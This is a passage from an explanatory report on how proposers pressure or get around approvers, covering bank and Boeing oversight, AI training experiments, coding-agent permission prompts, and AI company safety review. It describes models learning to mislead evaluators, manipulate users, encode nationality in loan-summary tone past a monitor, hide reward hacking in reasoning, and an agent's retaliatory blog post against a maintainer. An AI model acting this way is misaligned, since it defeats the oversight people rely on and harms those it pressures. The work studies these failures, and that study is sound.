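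Proposers were also still under pressure. In a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, only 47 percent responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) published the figure as evidence that Boeing still put speed ahead of quality. The other 53 percent may include neutral answers, so the result doesn't show that most teams had lowered their standards.

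### Approvers who hold firm

Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they can show how pressure works but not how often approval steps fail. Suppose executives pressure risk officers at 60 of 100 banks, and scandals occur at three of those 60 banks and two of the other 40. The scandal rate is 5 percent in both groups, but inquiries will find pressure behind most of the scandals, and each report may explain convincingly how the pressure led to a bad decision.

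Pressure could also be harmful without causing a scandal at most of the banks that have it. If all five scandals had occurred at the 60 banks with pressure, 55 of those banks would still have avoided one. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need to study the banks where nothing went wrong, and they seldom have a reason to. Berg could measure the effect of credit officers because the bank's records covered ordinary loans as well as bad ones.

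In its interviews at Boeing, the FAA spoke to working approvers instead of tracing a single bad approval, so it reached some of the people whom inquiries usually miss. One of them said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." Someone like that would count in a survey as an approver under pressure, even though the approval step had worked.

According to Boeing's engineering union (SPEEA, 2024), two engineers who served as approvers refused to give way under heavy pressure from the company, and then received performance reviews that damaged their careers. One of them appealed with the union's help. The union asked Boeing for a report on the matter that the company had given the FAA, and filed a complaint with the federal labour board when Boeing refused. The reviews seem to have been a consequence of the engineers' refusal, but this is the union's account of a dispute with the employer,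 and the union left open whether they amounted to retaliation in the formal sense. Colleagues who heard about the reviews would still have had reason to think that refusing was risky.

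## Experiments on AI models trained to win approval

With AI models, unlike banks, researchers can change how a proposer is rewarded or trained and see what difference it makes.

### Human evaluators and simulated users

One of the first such experiments with human judges was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward meant to reflect people's judgement of its answers. The model in the experiment answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and compared their verdicts on the model before and after RLHF.

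Training didn't make the model better at either task, but evaluators accepted its mistakes more often. The share of wrong answers they marked as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. The trained model made up or cherry-picked evidence for its answers, and its programs were harder to read. This is shading, although nobody had set out to train a misleading model. The evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with an hour for each answer, but approvers at work are often short of time too.

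In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users instead of people. They rewarded chat models for positive feedback from these users, some of whom were easy to manipulate, and the models reliably learned to deceive or manipulate users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

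Such targeting is hard to spot. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

Neither study measured pressure separately from other kinds of influence. The evaluators lost nothing by marking an answer wrong, and the simulated users had no job or client at risk. The approver in the experiments on MONA and decoupled approval also had nothing at stake, since it was a program with a fixed way of scoring. To measure pressure, researchers would need an approver with something to lose and an agent that could respond to a refusal, perhaps by arguing, flattering or warning about the consequences of delay. They could then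 compare how often the approver accepted the same bad proposal with and without those responses.

### A loan summary that gets past a monitor

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, a training method that doesn't reward an early step for the results of a later one, on three simulated tasks. One resembles a loan officer's work because the summary the model writes in the first step determines the decision in the second.

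The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. It received a loan application that stated the applicant's nationality, income, expenses and other details, and summarized the relevant facts. It then saw only its own summary and had to accept or reject the loan. A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which didn't learn during the experiment, acted as a monitor. It rated each summary from 0 to 10 for any mention of nationality, including hints, and the model lost one point for a rating of 10.

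The researchers invented the applications so that a model could score higher by cheating. The decision that counted as correct always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the applicant's finances (whether income exceeded expenses) only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that used it could average 1.

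Farquhar and colleagues trained the model five times with ordinary reinforcement learning and five times with MONA. Under both methods it learned to satisfy the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002. The MONA models scored about 0.4 on their decisions. The ordinary models scored well above that, so information about nationality must have been getting into their summaries. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary models' scores fell sharply, while the MONA models' scores hardly changed.

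One pair of summaries shows how the ordinary models did it. The applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the application described her as Welsh, the correct decision was to accept, and the model wrote that the loan was small relative to her income and that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it described her as English, the model wrote that her margin was extremely thin and that $5,000 was a significant sum for someone with so little to spare.

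The gloomier summary was more accurate, since the teacher had only $355 a year left over. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so a monitor would have had to compare the two to see the slant and penalise it. Swiss credit officers faced a similar problem when they had to take a loan officer's word about the quality of a firm's management. With an AI model, a tester can change one fact and ask for the summary again. This works like a backcheck and takes little effort, but the tester has to suspect the right fact.

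Nobody had told the model to hide anything. In most earlier experiments on hidden messages, researchers had suggested the scheme to the model. Farquhar and colleagues believe their experiment was the first to produce such messages through standard reinforcement learning. The model may not have planned this, because training would reinforce a gloomier tone for English applicants if that tone happened to score well.

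A developer who looked only at the scores would have preferred the ordinary models, because they made more "correct" decisions and the monitor raised no objections to them. They got past an AI approver, and the experiment measured shading.

In a follow-up, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model, which was no longer learning, make the loan decisions. They kept MONA but based the approval for each summary on the frozen model's decision after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. In the main experiment, one model had performed both steps and could have developed a private code. The frozen model couldn't learn a code, so the tone itself must have swayed it. Of the MONA experiments, this is the closest to a proposer influencing a separate approver, though the approver was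 still a model.

To reduce misleading answers, *RLHS* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of an AI's action before they rate it. This should reduce the reward for answers that merely sound good. Farquhar and colleagues object that judging by outcomes would bring back the problem in the loan task, and they would rather catch individual misleading answers by other methods. Compared with judging in advance, judging by results makes an overseer harder to fool with a single persuasive answer but easier to fool over several steps.

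### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the second MONA task, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's tests it passed. For example, if the program has to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, and the correct answer to all ten tests is "true", a program that always answers "true" will pass them all.

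Models with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. Their programs did well on those tests but badly on a thorough set that the researchers had held back. MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on the held-back ones. The results were similar across ten training runs for each method.

This was closer to a bypass than to shading. The tests were accurate, but passing them no longer showed that the program worked. The approver was again a model, combined with an automatic count of passed tests, and the experiment didn't measure pressure. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected its learning. MONA also still allows the simpler trick of writing a program that recognises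 each test and returns the expected answer.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, used a much simpler agent that pushed two boxes around a small grid. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the session when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and earn two points. Agents trained to look only one step ahead, with guidance from an overseer, pushed in one box, while those trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. Blocking the camera is a form of bypass because it disables a monitor, and the task had no approver to persuade.

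*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares ordinary training with MONA using the original team's published data, so the comparison isn't an independent confirmation. Agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of sessions and did what the designers wanted in 7.7 percent. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers wanted in 99.9 percent.

The MONA agents in that comparison had a perfect overseer, whose ratings came from a calculation of the best honest strategy. A real developer would have only an imperfect one, so Heath trained two simple programs on examples, one to estimate how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour and the other to estimate how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval score was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted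 only 11.9 percent of the time.

This is weak evidence that an imperfect approver is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might learn to do the task, to cheat, or both. One of the two programs in Heath's approver had also learned to recognise the cheating, an advantage that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

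### Decoupled approval in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world. Under decoupled approval, the approver scores a different action from the one the agent carries out. The agent's task was to collect apples. The world also contained pairs of blocks whose spacing recorded the agent's latest score, so the agent could raise its score by moving a block. The approver was a neural network trained to judge which actions led to more apples, and it didn't penalise tampering with the blocks.

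| Training method | Sessions with tampering | Average value of apples collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, the baseline, an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6 percent of sessions, presumably by bumping into them. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to that level when agents were trained with policy gradients, the usual method for language models.

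Most of the reduction came from replacing ordinary reward with approval, before any decoupling. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to short-sighted training, which, like MONA, gives an agent nothing to gain by preparing to tamper later. The approval agents still moved blocks they came across on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek them out. The researchers warn that short-sighted training may not be enough in tasks where a single action can have a larger effect.

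These figures are averages of only two training runs. Moving a block also changes the record of the approver's verdict but not the approver's judgement, so the experiment measured one way an agent can bypass its approver, which in this case was a model.

### What happens when developers penalise what a monitor sees

Uesato and colleagues also tried to detect tampering and punish it. They trained a network to recognise tampering and tested it on an agent that had learned to tamper when trained without a detector. The network identified every session in which that agent tampered. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector indicated possible tampering and ending the session if the estimated probability exceeded 50 percent.

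The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of sessions, and in 46 percent it did so without the detector ending the session. The tampering rate was no lower than the 78 percent for agents without a detector, though their rates varied by about 20 points between training runs. A detector that works well on existing behaviour can therefore fail once a model trains against it.

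Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. A model can avoid a penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in a way the monitor misses, and training may strengthen either.

The same problem arises when the monitor reads a model's reasoning. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they act. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study from the AI company OpenAI, researchers had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. They found that GPT-4o was good at catching reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task), and that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

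The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With enough of it, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions. The approver in this study was a model, and the concealment was a form of shading.

In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which this happened by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

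During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

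Suppose an approver reads the reasoning behind 500 solutions, rejects any in which the model admits to a shortcut and accepts the rest. At the start of training, 100 of the 500 involve shortcuts, and this number then rises by 26 percent, matching the rise in the suspicious features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model admits | 89 | 80 |
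| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Solutions the approver accepts | 411 | 420 |
| Share of accepted solutions with shortcuts | 3% | 11% |

The approver would see slightly fewer admissions and might think the problem was shrinking, even though the share of bad solutions getting through had roughly quadrupled. An approver who only searched for suspicious words would be even more misled, because those words became much rarer. Reading the reasoning would still expose almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so an admission remains useful evidence, but reasoning that looks clean is much less reassuring than before.

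The approver in Google's run was a scoring procedure, not a person, and the measurements again covered concealment rather than pressure. They also don't show that the model decided to deceive anyone, because dropping the incriminating words may have been easier to learn than avoiding the shortcuts.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. It accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview against the model's own reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood Research argues that it significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. An approver who relies on a model's reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, but the developer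 may not have noticed such a mistake.

A model's written reasoning can also become less informative without such a mistake. OpenAI has observed models reasoning more about how people or programs will score and oversee them, which it calls "metagaming". It warns that models may stop writing these thoughts in a form people can follow. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to plan how to get around an approver.

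If a developer uses an approver's refusals as a reward signal, the model can learn to leave whatever led to the refusals out of its reasoning. Google therefore avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. This preserves the reasoning as evidence, but developers then have to discourage shortcuts in other ways, such as better checks on the finished work.

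## AI agents in use: permission prompts and a rejected code change

People who use coding agents at work act as approvers many times a day. A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent can read the project's files without permission, but in manual mode it stops and shows the proposed action before it changes a file or runs a command. The developer can allow the action once, tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind, or refuse.

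Even someone who reads every prompt may not know what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command, on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py, a file the developer may never have opened.

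### What users approve, and what they stop seeing

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of these requests, which could mean that the commands are harmless or that the approvers are tired. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task, so they are willing to say no to it. The gap between these rates doesn't prove that users are careless about single commands. A user may reject a plan just to ask for a change, and if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9 percent of all commands.

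By June 2026, 49.5 percent of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow every command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command can. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had in effect switched off approval prompts for commands.

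Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned on a mode that skips permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts skipped. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the requests that reached a person, so it leaves out actions that ran without review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do; some cases involved both. These reports, like the inquiries into banks, can't show how often skipping the prompts leads to harm.

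### A dangerous command among routine ones

An approval rate can't show whether users would notice a bad request. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring.

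Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether to block each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
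| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands auto mode missed. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why more than four in five testers who saw a dangerous command early on approved it. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", not understood the command,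 or not cared.

The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk. A developer who approves the deletion of a company's database could lose months of work, so developers might well be more careful on a real project. On the other hand, the testers knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more attentive, and real developers answer prompts for months, often with a deadline. The 13.6 percent is therefore not a good estimate of how often working developers would catch a dangerous command.

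Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans, and an agent that can run for hours without interruption is a more useful product. Auto mode is also designed to block clearly dangerous commands, but it did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

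Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the system flagged. If it flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

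### When people do refuse

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overstepped.

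Their answers also varied sensibly with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. This experiment had no real stakes either, so a lack of stakes can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, all of which described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many routine ones.

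Fewer prompts alone didn't help. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action (always allow, ask each time, or never allow). They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They mostly chose "ask", and when the assistant did ask about an action that went too far, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people who had set no rules. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Assignment to this group wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited some of its members separately to fill it.

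### Why this is fatigue and not pressure

Developers' accounts fit the idea that repeated requests wear people down. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, while 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, but the tester study casts doubt on how well this selective attention works.

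Even developers who say they review code carefully often approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of action this way. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. Both surveys used volunteers who may not be typical, and people may overstate how careful they are.

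None of this evidence shows the agent making refusal harder. In the tester study, the dangerous command came from the vendor, and the agent neither argued for it nor reacted to a refusal. The users' impatience comes from their own wish to finish the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users must oversee the agent while doing their own work. The bank in Berg's study split the comparable roles between a loan officer and a credit officer. The broad permission rules are a form of bypass, but the approver creates them, not the proposer.

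An agent could still try to talk its approver into a yes, so Anthropic designed auto mode to hide the agent's explanations from the model that judges each action. The agent can't persuade that model that, say, the user has already agreed. When Anthropic included the explanations, along with the output of the agent's tools, the model became worse at catching actions that went too far. The agent's framing may have swayed it, or the longer record may have been harder to read. Users in manual mode don't have this protection, since they see everything the agent writes.

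### From tired approvals to training data

Fatigue could eventually affect the agent too, if developers train it on the answers of tired users. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a "potential" feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer treats that approval as evidence of success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make problems harder to notice, so users approve still more, even if the developer intends none of this.

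Some links in the loop have much better evidence than others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests make people less attentive | Documented by the tester study and by practitioners' own reports, with the reservations above |
| Developers train models on users' responses | Documented for Cursor's editing suggestions and coding agent, but Mitchell and colleagues give no example of a developer that uses answers to permission prompts as reward |
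| Training on approval produces answers that mislead the approver | Documented in experiments with hurried evaluators and simulated users, but not with users tired by permission prompts |
| The trained agent makes its users less attentive, so the next round of approvals is worse | Conjecture |

Even without the last link, approvals from tired users would make poor training data. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for each approved command and 0 for each refused one, and users approve every safe command. At the testers' approval rates, a dangerous command would earn an average of 0.83 early in a session and 0.95 after 50 prompts, compared with 1 for a safe command. If the dangerous command were a shortcut that earned an extra 0.1 by finishing the task sooner, training on the early answers would still favour the safe command, but training on the late ones would favour the shortcut.

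In this example the agent learns to take more risks, but not to tire or mislead anyone. For the whole loop to operate, training would also have to change how the agent presents its requests in a way that reduces users' attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but don't carry out, a test of whether an agent's style shifts as its users show signs of fatigue, for instance towards more confident or more skimmable text. If a program makes most of the decisions, as in auto mode, there will be fewer approvals from tired users to train on, although a model trained on the program's decisions could instead learn what the program misses.

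### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected its code change. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and it is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database republished. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every new contribution. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

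The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused him of prejudice and said he had refused the change out of insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom". It drew on his past contributions and personal information from the internet, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

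The post made refusal more damaging to Shambaugh's reputation, and it shows why pressuring the approver can be easier than improving the code. No improvement could have satisfied a rule about who submitted the code, and an agent can write an angry post in minutes.

The pressure failed to get the change into Matplotlib, and the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it. But about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. He believes a similar attack would work on someone with less experience of AI agents or with something to hide. Another maintainer who had read about the case might also hesitate to reject an agent's code.

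### Who was behind the attack

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog about its work, and had then sent it only short messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. If that is true, the operator had given up the chance to stop the post, much as Claude Code users give up the chance to stop an action when they turn off permission prompts.

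The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, not to let anyone bully or intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit these instructions, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared.

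Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's activity log gives some support to the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have done this by hand, but the pattern doesn't rule out a single message from the operator telling the agent to retaliate. The operator's account can't be verified, and the operator has a reason to play down their own part. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

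Even if the agent acted alone, there is no evidence that a reward for approval caused the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies, so it is hard to connect the post with how any one of them was trained. The agent's instructions are a simpler explanation. An agent told to submit fixes and not to back down could treat a refusal as an obstacle even if its training had never rewarded acceptance. It may also have been imitating the many angry posts that people have written after similar disputes. Researchers could test the effect of the instructions by giving agents the same job with and without the combative lines, refusing their code, and comparing their responses. To test whether reward matters, they would have to keep the instructions the same and vary whether training rewarded acceptance.

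## Safety reviewers and outside evaluators of AI companies

A company that wants to release an AI model is a proposer too, since it can't sell access to the model until it releases it. Its safety staff and outside evaluators test the model and may find reasons to delay. They are approvers only if the release requires their consent, and most of them don't have that power.

### Who can stop a release

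At the leading developers, executives, directors and internal committees hold the power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assessed a model's dangerous capabilities and recommended safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then made the decision. The board could reverse it, and a board committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

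In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether to go ahead, though they had to inform the board first. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could not be generally released until one of the company's own governance bodies accepted a safety case, a written argument that the risks were low enough.

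Under these rules most safety staff could only advise, and the people with a veto also had to think about the company's commercial success. The credit officers in Berg's mortgage study were in a stronger position, because they made the final decision and earned nothing extra when the bank lent more. An executive who can overrule a safety adviser has little need to pressure one, so a lack of complaints about pressure would be weak evidence that the advice made any difference.

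Outside evaluators have even less control over releases. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 for deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods. These tests supplemented OpenAI's own tests under its framework. The groups could report their findings, but under the framework OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

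### What embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outsiders look more closely at their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

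| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who grants access | Anthropic, at close to an employee's level | OpenAI, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who pays | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | Not clear |
| Who decides whether to publish | METR | The assessors |
| What the company may hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

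METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A company with the right to redact can still remove much of the evidence. In November, METR published its first results under these terms in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move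 faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. As with the missing repair estimate, people can draw conclusions from missing information only if they know it's missing. But they can't conclude much from these redactions, because a company would want to hide a valuable research method from its competitors whether or not the method was dangerous. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check its conclusions.

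Part of the difficulty probably came from the subject of the assessment, because the evidence on how a company speeds up its research includes trade secrets. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

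### An evaluator that the company pays

Anthropic also has an arrangement much closer to an ordinary audit. In September 2026 it hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors.

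Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. To earn that money back, Accenture will need clients, and a reputation for harsh reports could put them off.

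Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's fees would hardly hurt it. But the research on company audits found that local offices and individual partners lost business after adverse opinions, even at very large firms. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, may depend on Anthropic far more than its parent does. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which may give it another reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

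### The White House deadlines

Six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors by the end of 2026. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

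In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

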